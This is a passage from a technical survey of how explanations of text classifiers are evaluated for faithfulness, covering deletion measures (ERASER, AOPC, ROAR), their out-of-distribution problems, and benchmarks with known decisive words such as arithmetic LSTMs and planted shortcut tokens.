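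Their remedy starts with an attack. A second selector, the attacker, picks words from each text that lead the predictor to the wrong class. If the predictor has learned that a full stop means positive, the attacker only has to pick a full stop from a negative review. If the predictor relies on phrases like "acting is superb", the attacker will rarely find one in a negative review. For two classes, with $h$ for the ordinary mask and $h^a$ for the attacker's, the attacker minimises

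$$\text{CE}\big(m_p(h^a \odot x),\; 1 - y\big)$$

and the predictor minimises

$$\text{CE}\big(m_p(h \odot x),\; y\big) + \text{CE}\big(m_p(h^a \odot x),\; (0.5, 0.5)\big)$$

The second term trains the predictor to treat the attacker's words as uninformative. The predictor then stops using the full stop as a signal, so picking it does not help the selector.

In a mixed review, the attacker may find genuine evidence for the other class, such as "slow" in a positive review, and the predictor then learns to discount a real reason. Liu and colleagues calculate how far this can go. If the selector finds a positive phrase in a share $P_1$ of positive reviews and the attacker finds one in a share $P_2$ of negative reviews, the predictor settles on a probability of

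$$1 - \frac{P_2}{2(P_1 + P_2)}$$

for the positive class. With shares of 0.9 and 0.3, this is 0.875. Even if the phrase is equally common in both classes, it is still 0.75, so the predictor becomes less confident but does not change its answer.

Without the remedy, the attacker usually succeeded on the beer reviews. With it, the success rate fell to around 50%. This drop was expected, because the remedy trains the predictor to be undecided on exactly the words the attacker selects. The quality of the rationales is a more independent test. The table shows F1 scores for the overlap between rationales of about 10% of the text and the words that annotators marked. FR, an earlier method against collusion, has the selector and the predictor share an encoder.

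| Dataset | Lei-style model | with attack training | FR | with attack training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 48.8 | 57.8 | 50.8 | 57.7 |
| Beer, aroma | 63.7 | 66.6 | 64.2 | 66.9 |
| Beer, palate | 58.7 | 62.0 | 60.2 | 62.6 |
| Hotel, location | 47.1 | 51.7 | 57.1 | 57.3 |
| Hotel, service | 33.5 | 47.1 | 44.8 | 47.7 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 31.6 | 36.4 | 38.7 | 39.4 |

Attack training improved every one of these scores, and also those for beer rationales of 20% and 30%. But the gains over FR on hotel reviews are small, and all these experiments used a single random seed. Holvoet's models differed so much between initialisations that a gain of 0.2 or 0.7 points could easily be chance. Agreement with annotators measures plausibility, so the improvement shows that the selectors found more sensible words but does not rule out that a code remains. Accuracy would not have revealed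 the difference. On hotel service, F1 rose by 13.6 points while accuracy fell from 97.5% to 97.0%.

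## Sufficiency, comprehensiveness and other deletion measures

To test whether a classifier used the words in a highlight, researchers can delete those words, or keep them and delete everything else.

### The ERASER benchmark

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned these experiments into the formulas that most later papers use. Let $c$ be the class that a model predicts for the full text $x$, and let $p_c$ be the probability it gives to that class. For a rationale $r$,

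$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p_c(x) - p_c(x_{\setminus r}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p_c(x) - p_c(r)$$

where $x_{\setminus r}$ is the text without the rationale. Higher comprehensiveness is better, because losing the real reasons should make the model less confident. Lower sufficiency is better, because the real reasons alone should nearly reproduce the prediction. The name is confusing, since a more sufficient rationale gets a lower number. Some researchers, including Chrysostomou and Aletras and Namazov and colleagues, report a reversed version in which higher is better.

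The benchmark consists of seven existing datasets in a common format, all with rationales marked by people.

| Dataset | Task | Training examples | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Result of a medical trial | 7,958 | 4,761 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 6,363 | 3,583 |
| Movie Reviews | Positive or negative | 1,600 | 774 |
| FEVER | Claim supported or refuted | 97,957 | 327 |
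| MultiRC | Answer to a reading question right or wrong | 24,029 | 303 |
| CoS-E | Multiple-choice common-sense questions | 8,733 | 28 |
| e-SNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 911,938 | 16 |

For methods that score every token, DeYoung and colleagues keep the highest-scoring tokens, up to the average length of the human rationales in each dataset. To depend less on one length, they also average each measure over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. Their formula has six terms, apparently because it also counts an empty rationale, which has a comprehensiveness of zero and so lowers the average comprehensiveness by a sixth. Later papers average five lengths or leave out the 1%. In a 16-token example, 1% and 5% are both less than one token, so the result depends on rounding.

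The table shows these averages for three of the datasets. The classifier was BERT with a recurrent layer on top.

| Scores | Movies: compr. | Movies: suff. | FEVER: compr. | FEVER: suff. | e-SNLI: compr. | e-SNLI: suff. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.212 | 0.014 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.136 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.037 | 0.122 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
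| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.034 | 0.122 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

The random row is the baseline for the others. On FEVER, attention weights do no better than random scores, and on e-SNLI their sufficiency is worse than random. LIME does best throughout, but it computes its scores by deleting words, so a deletion measure may favour it. DeYoung and colleagues did not apply the measures to rationale models, which they considered faithful by construction. That exemption is hard to justify because a selector can encode the label in its choice of words.

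### The measures on three words

The three-word network gives "superb", "but" and "slow" together a score of 2. A sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, turns this score into a probability of 0.88 for the positive class.

| Rationale | Probability with it alone | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.76 | −0.12 |
| slow | 0.27 | 0.99 | −0.11 | 0.61 |
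| superb, slow | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.61 | −0.07 |

"Superb" does well on both measures. Its sufficiency is negative because the network is more confident with "superb" alone than with the full text. Under the formula, a negative value is better than zero, even though the rationale does not reproduce the original prediction exactly.

The network did use "slow", which has a relevance of −3, but the word scores badly on both measures. Its comprehensiveness is negative because the network becomes more confident without it. This shows that the word counted against the decision, which is a fault only if the highlight is supposed to mark support. DeYoung and colleagues call a negative value counter-intuitive if the rationale was the reason for the prediction, and *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) takes it as a sign that the scores may not be faithful. For the same reason, both measures get worse in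 the last row of the table, where "slow" is added to the rationale, even though the addition makes the rationale a fuller account of what the network used.

The sigmoid also makes opposing words look unimportant. Removing "superb" lowers the score by 4 and removing "slow" raises it by 3, but the probability falls by 0.76 in the first case and rises by only 0.11 in the second, because a probability of 0.88 can rise by at most 0.12. For confident predictions, measures based on probabilities therefore barely reflect the evidence against them.

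The sufficiency of a rationale equals the comprehensiveness of all the words outside it, because keeping only the rationale means deleting the rest. The −0.12 for "superb" is therefore also the comprehensiveness of "but" and "slow" together. The same rationale can still score very differently on the two measures. If a text gives the same reason twice, a rationale that contains only one copy can have perfect sufficiency and a comprehensiveness of zero.

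### Deletion curves

Instead of choosing a few lengths, researchers can delete the words one by one and plot the probability after each step. If the ranking is good, the curve drops quickly when the most relevant words go first and stays high when the least relevant go first. In the three-word network, with the words ranked by relevance, the curves are:

| Order of deletion | Start | After 1 word | After 2 words | After 3 words | Average drop |
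|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb, but, slow | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| slow, but, superb | 0.88 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

The average drop is called the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big( p_c(x) - p_c(x_{\setminus r_{1:i}}) \big)$$

Here $r_{1:i}$ are the first $i$ of the $N$ words in the chosen order. If the most relevant words are deleted first, the average is comprehensiveness averaged over every number of deleted words. Deleting the least relevant words first keeps the most relevant ones for as long as possible, so the average is then a form of sufficiency and should be low. Achtibat and colleagues combine both measures in the area between the two curves, which is 0.53 here. Insertion curves start with an empty text and add words until the text is complete.

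The curve for "superb, but, slow" rises at the end, from 0.12 to 0.50, because this network outputs 0.50 for an empty text. That output affects the area but is unrelated to the quality of the ranking. A mistake in the ranking can also leave the area unchanged. Deleting "superb", then "slow", then "but" gives the same first curve, since "but" alone and "slow" alone both have a probability of 0.27. Only deletion in the opposite order distinguishes the two rankings.

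### Texts unlike the training data

The main objection to all these measures is that a text with missing words is unlike anything the model was trained on. If the probability falls, the cause may be the lost evidence or the unfamiliar input.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how large the effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, using images rather than text. Their network classified 76.68% of ordinary photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant. A new network trained on equally damaged photographs reached 63.53%, so the photographs still contained much of the information, which the original network could not use.

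Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, put the objection differently. They argue that, for a given trained model, the change in words clearly caused the change in output, because nothing else changed. The problem is that the model's response to the altered text can depend on more than what it learned from its data. They imagine a BERT classifier that has learned to label single words. To explain one of its decisions, a researcher replaces the word with BERT's mask token, a placeholder for a hidden word, and compares the outputs. The training data never included a lone mask token, so the random initial parameters and the training settings largely determine the output for it. People expect a highlight to show what a model learned from its data, and a measure that partly reflects a random seed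 does not show that.

This version of the objection seems better because it also explains when the problem is tolerable. Someone who only wants to predict how a particular model will respond to shortened texts can use the measured change as it is.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues answer the objection by retraining. Their procedure, ROAR (remove and retrain), ranks the pixels of every training and test image, replaces the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, and trains five new networks from scratch on the altered images for each setting. The new networks should lose more accuracy when the ranking is better.

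The first check of the procedure used artificial data with 16 features, four of them informative. A ranking that puts those four last should score badly. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly under this ranking, as it would under a good one. When the model was retrained, accuracy held until 75% of the features were gone and removal reached the informative ones.

After retraining, plain gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than random rankings on three collections of photographs, although they had looked effective without retraining. Methods that averaged the squares of 15 noisy gradient estimates, or took their variance, did much better.

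ROAR measures the accuracy of retrained networks instead of the model it was meant to explain. For the classifier that labels Dana Whitlock's reviews from her name, a faithful method would rank her name first. But a classifier retrained without the name would learn to use "superb" instead, and its accuracy might not fall at all. ROAR would then rate the faithful ranking as poor. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that retraining changes the model and that a good ranking can look poor until every redundant input has been removed. ROAR also evaluates rankings over a whole dataset and cannot check a single explanation.

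They also tried keeping the top-ranked pixels and retraining, but found that this did not distinguish well between the methods. FRESH does much the same with text, and the choice of scoring method made a large difference on IMDB, so the finding about images may not hold for text.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) lists eleven studies that used ROAR to compare methods, but describes the choice of measure as still contentious.

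### Training on masked text

Hase and colleagues train a single model to handle missing words. During training, they add a copy of every text with only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens left, and give the copy the original's label. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by an average of 0.7 points. It raised accuracy on texts with random words removed by up to 22.9 points.

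They also compared five ways of removing a token from the input of a normally trained model. The best were replacing it with the mask token and blocking attention to it. With BERT on SST, replacing word vectors with zeros could leave accuracy 10.45 points lower than using the mask token. With RoBERTa, deleting the token was up to 4.72 points worse than the best option. Filling the gap with words proposed by a language model was often more than 10 points worse, even though it produces the most natural text. For models trained on masked texts, the choice of method made little difference.

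Training on masked text also changes the scores that explanations get. The table gives results in percentage points for SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The Anchors method searches for a small set of words that almost always preserves the prediction. Random search tries about 1,000 random rationales and keeps the one that scores best on the measure.

| Method | Suff., normal training | Suff., masked training | Compr., normal training | Compr., masked training |
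|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 20.00 | 27.08 | 82.18 | 75.34 |
| Anchors | 11.93 | 30.96 | 55.72 | 48.86 |
| Integrated gradients | 43.76 | 32.91 | 34.01 | 43.22 |
| Random search | −1.54 | 15.38 | 87.36 | 84.63 |

Anchors has better sufficiency than LIME on the normally trained model but worse sufficiency on the model trained with masking, so how unfamiliar the inputs are to a model can affect which method scores better. Most scores are also worse after masked training. Hase and colleagues explain that it is easier to push a model's confidence to an extreme with inputs unlike those in its training data, and they warn against preferring the normally trained model because it seems easier to explain.

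The success of random search casts some doubt on the measures. It beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons without using any theory of how the model works.

This reply applies only when the evaluator controls training. A bank that wants to check explanations of a classifier already in use would have to replace it, and the replacement might rely on different words. The training masks are also random, while an explanation method selects words by relevance, so a text reduced to its most relevant 5% may still be unusual for the model. Hase and colleagues do not claim that their method removes all influence of the random seed.

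### Removing part of a word

Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, leave the model unchanged and delete parts of token vectors instead of whole tokens. For a token with importance $a$ between 0 and 1, they keep each number in its vector with probability $a$ when measuring sufficiency and $1-a$ when measuring comprehensiveness. If "superb" has an importance of 0.8, a 768-number vector keeps about 614 numbers for sufficiency and 154 for comprehensiveness. The method doesn't require a rationale length, and it uses the sizes of the importance scores as well as their order.

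They start from normalised versions of the ERASER measures, in which higher is better for both. With $b$ for the drop in probability when the whole text becomes zeros, these simplify to

$$\text{NC} = \frac{\max(0, \text{comprehensiveness})}{b}, \qquad \text{NS} = 1 - \frac{\max(0, \text{sufficiency})}{b}$$

Normalised values can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. In the three-word network, where $b$ is 0.38, "superb" has a normalised comprehensiveness of 2.0, because removing it lowers the probability below that of an empty text, and "slow" has a normalised sufficiency of −0.61.

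To test the soft versions, Zhao and Aletras paired the scores from five explanation methods with random scores for the same texts and counted how often the real method scored better on each measure. It did so in 52.9% of cases with soft comprehensiveness and 39.4% with the ordinary version. For sufficiency, the figures were 46.2% with the soft version and 34.9% with the ordinary one.

The soft measures do better, but random guessing would score 50%. The scores may be low partly because the formulas set negative values to zero, so two explanations can tie, and a tie counts as a failure. Some of the explanation methods may also have been little better than random on these models. Either way, the result only weakly supports using even the soft measures to judge individual explanations.

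Soft deletion only partly answers the original objection, since a vector with most of its numbers missing is also unusual. It also makes the result depend on the scale of the scores. If one method gives three words importances of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and another gives them half as much, the sufficiency test keeps 60% of the numbers for the first and 30% for the second, even though they agree on the words' relative importance. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) criticises the measures on these grounds and corrects for the expected loss of information. Soft deletion also requires converting signed relevances to values between 0 and 1, which can discard the sign.

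### Does the sign match the effect?

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, proposed a separate check on signs. They take the token $x^*$ with the largest score in absolute value, remove it, and count a violation if

$$w(x^*) \cdot \big(p_c(x) - p_c(x_{\setminus x^*})\big) < 0$$

where $w(x^*)$ is the token's score. A positive score should mean that removing the token lowers the probability. In the three-word network, relevance passes, because "superb" has the largest score and its removal lowers the probability. A method that gave "slow" the largest positive score would fail.

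The table shows the share of violations for attention weights and three modified versions. VQA contains questions about images.

| Score | Yelp | AgNews | VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Attention times gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Attention times sign of gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Attention times size of gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |

Attention weights cannot be negative, so they cannot mark a word as counting against the decision. Liu and colleagues conclude that a method must be able to identify the direction of an effect. The last row complicates this conclusion, because the size of the gradient alone reduces violations at least as much as its sign does, while leaving every score positive. Apparently, picking a top word that really supports the prediction also helps.

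When Liu and colleagues grouped explanations by their rate of violations, the groups had very similar scores on sufficiency, comprehensiveness and two other measures, so these measures did not detect the problem. On some image-question models, attention had violations in about 40% of cases but still scored well on sufficiency. The sign test takes little computation and is worth adding for any method meant to separate support from opposition. However, it examines only one token per text, and because it is also a deletion test, strange inputs can distort its results too. Liu and colleagues tried to limit this by averaging over three ways of removing a token.

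### When the measures disagree

Faithfulness metrics can disagree about which explanation method is best. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, applied four methods to the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". LIME ranked last and occlusion first on sufficiency, but LIME ranked first and occlusion last on the share of words that must be removed before the predicted label changes.

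Chan and colleagues devised the comparison with random scores, which Zhao and Aletras later used, to decide which measures to trust. They call the share of pairs that a measure ranks correctly its diagnosticity. The table gives the average diagnosticity for BERT on SST, IMDB and AgNews, and the average number of times the model must run per text. Each dataset has 8,000 pairs of explanations.

| Measure | Diagnosticity | Model runs |
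|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 5 |
| Correlation of importance with probability as words are added | 73.3% | 87.1 |
| Share of words removed before the label changes | 67.6% | 39.4 |
| Correlation of importance with occlusion | 66.9% | 87.1 |
| Whether removing the top word changes the label | 8.1% | 1 |

The last measure fails because removing one word rarely changes the label, so most pairs are tied. Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which have high diagnosticity and need few model runs.

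That recommendation holds for detecting useless explanations, but the test behind it does not show that the measures can rank two reasonable methods, which is what researchers usually need them for. The test also assumes that real methods are more faithful than random scores, and two of the methods it used, LIME and occlusion, themselves work by deletion. Zhao and Aletras used neither of these methods, normalised the measures and got much lower figures, which shows how much the result depends on such choices. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) replaces the random explanations with a comparison based on edited models.

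The ranking of good methods can depend on how they are tested. When You and colleagues compared the two ways of propagating relevance through attention, which one scored better varied with the measure and the dataset. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that researchers have defined faithfulness in several non-equivalent ways. One of its examples is a measure that checks whether the token scores add up to the change in output from a reference input, which a method designed to have this property passes automatically.

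### Comparing different models

A researcher may also want to know whether one classifier is easier to explain than another. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show that ordinary deletion measures cannot answer this. They take two linear models with four inputs, all equal to 1, so the exact contributions are known:

| Contributions | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
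| 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.35 |

Both explanations are perfect, but the model that concentrates on one input gets better values. The values also depend on how inputs combine. If either of two inputs is enough to produce an effect, even the best deletion order has low comprehensiveness, because the first deletion changes nothing.

The best achievable value therefore differs from model to model. On short Yelp reviews, it was around 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and 0.8 for one BERT model, so a comprehensiveness of 0.25 would be excellent for one and poor for the other. Edin and colleagues rescale each value between the lowest and highest that any deletion order can reach:

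$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}{\text{AOPC}_{\max} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}$$

Trying all orders is feasible only for very short texts, since ten words can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways. For longer texts, a search can extend only the most promising orders. With BERT, this search took about a minute for 100 tokens and ten minutes for 512.

Rescaling often changed the ranking of models but had little effect on the ranking of explanation methods within a model. On SST, the rank correlation between the original and rescaled sufficiency values was 0.43 for models and 0.92 for methods, where 1 means the same order. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that compared models without rescaling, and they consider those conclusions doubtful. The point also applies to studies of modified models. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, for example, examines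 how removing attention layers affects faithfulness, but removing them may also change the limits. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) reports normalised curves alongside comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

A rescaled value of 1 means that no other ranking does better on the measure, but the ranking can still be wrong about the model. In the three-word network, the ranking "superb, slow, but" reaches the maximum of 0.58 even though it puts the last two words in the wrong order.

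### Sufficiency and the words outside the rationale

Researchers also compute sufficiency for human-marked rationales, hoping to learn how informative these are for a model. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, tested this interpretation on six datasets with four models, including BERT. They expected that if a human rationale alone nearly reproduced the prediction, the model would classify the text well and benefit from training that directed its attention to the rationale.

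The results went against this. The comparison was between the tenth of texts with the highest sufficiency values, where the rationale alone did worst relative to the full text, and the tenth with the lowest. In the task where attention training had helped BERT most, the trained model's accuracy was 62 percentage points higher on the texts with the highest values. In the task where it had helped least, the difference was 15 points. GPT-Neo, a small language model, showed the same pattern, with differences of 75 and 38 points, but for ModernBERT the differences were only 1 and −7.

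Kamp and colleagues conclude that sufficiency reflects the effect of the words outside the rationale, and propose calling it "contextual impact". The name fits, since sufficiency is the change in probability when those words are added back. In one of their examples, the model gives the phrase "the greatest family-oriented" a higher probability of being positive than the full sentence, because the rest of the sentence shifts the prediction towards negative. Average sufficiency also varied by model, and was positive for BERT but negative for ModernBERT for the same human rationales.

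The link between high sufficiency values and correct predictions may be partly arithmetic. Kamp and colleagues use the probability of the correct label in their example. If they did so throughout, that probability would start low for a misclassified text and could not fall far, so the sufficiency value could not be very high. The probability can fall much further for a correctly classified text because it starts high.

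Comparing rationales for the same text and model avoids this difficulty. The predicted class has the same probability on the full text whichever rationale is used, so the rationale with the lowest sufficiency value gives that class the highest probability when used alone as input.

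## Tests in which the decisive words are known

With deletion measures, researchers infer what a model used from how it responds to altered texts. They can avoid that inference by building a task in which only certain inputs determine the answer and checking whether an explanation method finds them.

First, though, researchers have to show that the model uses the words meant to be decisive, because it may have reached the right answer another way. If someone writes Dana Whitlock's name under the positive reviews in the training data, a model may still rely on the word "superb". An explanation that highlights the name would then be wrong, even though the task was designed to make the name decisive.

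### Adding and subtracting two numbers

Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, trained small recurrent networks to do arithmetic. Each input is a sequence of steps, and each step has two slots, one holding a number and the other a zero. At two random steps the number is in the first slot, and at all others it is in the second:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
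|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First slot | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Second slot | 0.7 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 |

The network has to add the two first-slot numbers or subtract the later one from the earlier one, which here gives 1.5 or 0.3. Arras and colleagues trained 50 LSTMs for each task, each with a single hidden unit, and tested them on sequences of 13 or 14 steps. The mean squared error was below 0.0001, so a typical answer was off by less than 0.01. The other numbers are random and unrelated to the answer, so a network can be this accurate only by using the right two.

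The table shows the average share of relevance, ignoring signs, that each method assigned to these two numbers. For subtraction it also shows the correlation between each number and its relevance, which should be 1 for the first number and −1 for the second. Contextual decomposition, a method for LSTMs, splits the final state into a part due to one word and a part due to the rest.

| Method | Addition: share | Subtraction: share | First number | Second number |
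|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance, all to the signal | 99.95% | 99.3% | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Gradient times input | 99.68% | 98.3% | 0.98 | −0.99 |
| Contextual decomposition | 99.92% | 49.4% | −0.26 | −0.50 |
| Relevance, half each | 54.09% | 42.3% | 0.08 | −0.29 |
| Occlusion | 99.82% | 25.4% | 0.99 | −0.69 |
| Relevance, proportional | 18.14% | 15.0% | 0.03 | −0.08 |

On subtraction, the proportional rule did no better than spreading relevance evenly, which would give two steps out of 13 or 14 about 15% of the total.

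The subtraction task favors the all-to-signal rule in one respect. To subtract, the network has to register which number came first, and Arras and colleagues say it does this through its gates. A rule that gives gates some relevance could therefore be right to assign relevance to steps other than the two numbers. But this hardly justifies correlations near zero, since the answer depends directly on both numbers.

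*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2019) also derives the all-to-signal rule from a Taylor expansion. The product of a gate and a signal is zero when the signal is zero, so the nearest root point leaves the gate unchanged and the gate's term in the expansion is zero. Sixt and Landgraf's objection to such derivations also applies here, so the arithmetic results are better evidence for the rule than this derivation.

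### Why occlusion fails at subtraction

Occlusion works for addition, but in subtraction it assigns only a quarter of its total relevance to the right numbers. Arras and colleagues suggest that this happens because the network was trained only on inputs with two relevant numbers and "gets confused" when one is missing.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because three quarters of the total falls on numbers that the network should ignore, and blanking one of those leaves both relevant numbers in place. Blanking a step also puts zeros in both slots, which never happened in training and probably contributes to the problem. This did little harm in the addition task, but subtraction depends on order, and a blank step may disturb how a single hidden unit tracks that order.

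This result matters when occlusion is used as a reference, as You and colleagues did for BERT. Judged by agreement with occlusion, the best explanation of these subtraction networks would put most of its relevance on irrelevant numbers. BERT's original training included mask tokens, so a missing word may disturb it less. Still, low agreement with occlusion is not enough to reject an explanation method.

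### The same methods on sentiment

Arras and colleagues then explained a larger LSTM that sorts film-review sentences into five classes. As in the newsgroup experiment, they deleted the words most relevant to the true class from correctly classified texts and the least relevant from misclassified ones. This time they deleted up to three words from each of 1,849 sentences. They scaled the resulting change in accuracy so that random deletion is 0 and occlusion, measured in probabilities, is 100.

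| Method | Correct sentences | Misclassified sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance, all to the signal | 97 | 49 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
| Gradient times input | 66 | 31 |
| Squared gradient | 35 | −18 |
| Relevance, proportional | 15 | 11 |
| Relevance, half each | −3 | 3 |

Here nobody knows the decisive words, and occlusion has an advantage because it computes its scores with the same kind of deletion that the test uses. Even so, the all-to-signal rule comes impressively close to occlusion on correctly classified sentences with one backward pass. On misclassified sentences, the rule achieves only half of occlusion's effect.

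Arras and colleagues say that passing the arithmetic test is necessary but not sufficient for trusting a method on harder tasks. The sentiment results cast some doubt on whether it is necessary, because contextual decomposition failed at subtraction and still scored 92 on sentiment. The arithmetic test did correctly predict that the proportional and half rules would do badly.

They also averaged the relevances from the all-to-signal rule over many short phrases. In 213 phrases like "not good" that the network classified as negative, the average relevance for the negative class was 2.5 for the negation and −1.4 for the positive word. In phrases like "very good", the average relevance for the very positive class was 1.1 for the intensifier and 4.5 for the positive word. These signs are as expected, but a network that simply added a negative value for "not" to a positive value for "good" would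 produce the same pattern, so the averages don't show that the network has learned how "not" changes the meaning of "good". The network also misclassified "it never fails to engage us", apparently because "fails" outweighed "never".

### Networks with weights set by hand

In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) sets every weight of the LSTMs by hand, so what they compute is known. One of them decides whether a string contains more a's than b's by adding a fixed amount to a counter for each "a" and subtracting the same amount for each "b".

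For "aabbb", relevance propagation with the all-to-signal rule highlights only the last "b". Relevance passes to an earlier state in proportion to that state's value, and the counter is back at zero after "aabb", so the state there receives none. If the counter were tiny instead of zero, the state would receive a tiny relevance, and dividing by the same tiny value would restore the earlier letters' full shares. The stabiliser in the epsilon rule reduces these shares, and with a counter value of 0.0001 and Hao's stabiliser of 0.001, each earlier letter gets only about 9% of its full share.

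To test this, Hao made the gates slightly leaky, so that the counter no longer returned exactly to zero. The share of test strings with such blanks fell from 99.8% to 0.2%, although the leakiest network was only 90.1% accurate. A trained text classifier is unlikely to balance praise and criticism so exactly in all its units at once, but the example shows that a blank word may have mattered.

Two other networks detect whether a string contains certain pairs of letters in order, such as an "a" somewhere before a "b". They give the same answer for every string, but one uses counters and the other steps through a list of states. For "aacb", Hao expects a good explanation to mark both a's and the "b", but relevance propagation marks only the "b" in both networks. In the counting network, this happens because an "a" only allows a later "b" to raise the decisive counter. Occlusion also gives both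 a's zero in that network, but because either "a" is enough without the other.

Each of the five methods Hao tested produced wrong explanations for at least one network. On a further task, naming the next closing bracket, only relevance propagation gave reasonable results. But whether an explanation is wrong depends partly on how relevance is defined. Hao counts a letter as relevant if it belongs to one of the pairs, but someone who counts only letters whose removal changes the answer would accept the zeros for the two a's.

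### Texts spliced from several documents

Hand-built networks are very different from a classifier trained on newsgroup posts. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) test such a classifier on artificial texts in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*. They shuffle the sentences of a test set, join them in groups of ten, and have the classifier label each group. If it chooses "electronics", the word an explanation ranks as most relevant should be in a sentence from an electronics post.

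Scoring highlights in spliced texts requires no human annotators, and a highlight can count as correct even if people would reject it. For example, the surname "Kolstad" occurs 13 times in the collection, 11 of them in electronics posts, so a classifier has probably learned to use it. Human annotators did not mark it, but in a spliced text it counts as a hit if it comes from an electronics post.

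Poerner and colleagues also tested explanations on subject-verb agreement, counting a hit only if the subject was the most relevant word. They applied the all-to-signal rule to gates. The table includes their own variant of LIME, which classifies random snippets of up to six words instead of deleting words.

| Method | Spliced posts, LSTM | Spliced posts, convolutional network | Agreement, LSTM |
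|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Occlusion | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| LIME with snippets | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Random word | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.27 |

Relevance propagation and gradient times input tie on the convolutional network, where they are nearly the same method. Their results differ on the LSTM, where the methods themselves differ more. The snippet method is best on spliced posts, but on the subject-verb agreement test it barely beats always choosing the word before the verb, which scores 0.66. A six-word snippet is often too short to contain both the subject and the end of the sentence. Relevance propagation is among the most consistent methods across both tests.

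However, Poerner and colleagues only assume that the classifier relies on the matching sentences. A positive restaurant review can contain a complaint, and "few" is a good clue to a plural verb even though it is not the subject. They argue that such errors affect all methods and leave the comparison valid. This is reasonable for large differences, such as 0.79 versus 0.59, but less so for 0.83 versus 0.79. The test is also lenient, because any word in a matching sentence counts as a hit, even "the". With only two classes, as in their spliced Yelp reviews, picking a word at random scores between 0.66 and 0.70.

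### Planted shortcuts

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, make the decisive words certain by inventing them. They copy some texts from a dataset, insert new tokens that occur nowhere else, and set the label by a rule. The altered copies make the dataset 20% larger. There are three rules:

- In the single-token rule, one invented token means label 0 and another means label 1.
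- In the context rule, these tokens determine the label only if a third invented token is also present.
- In the ordered-pair rule, both tokens are present and the one that comes first determines the label.

Two checks show that the models learned the rule. On new texts that all contain the shortcut, they were at least 99.7% accurate. Models trained on the original data scored 50% on the same texts, so nothing else in the texts predicted the label. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 points on average.

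The table shows the share of shortcut tokens that each method ranked first, for the first rule, or in the top two, for the others. The texts are film-review sentences from SST. Integrated gradients started from the unknown-word vector for the LSTM and the mask token for BERT.

| Method | LSTM: single | LSTM: context | LSTM: pair | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
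| Size of the gradient | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

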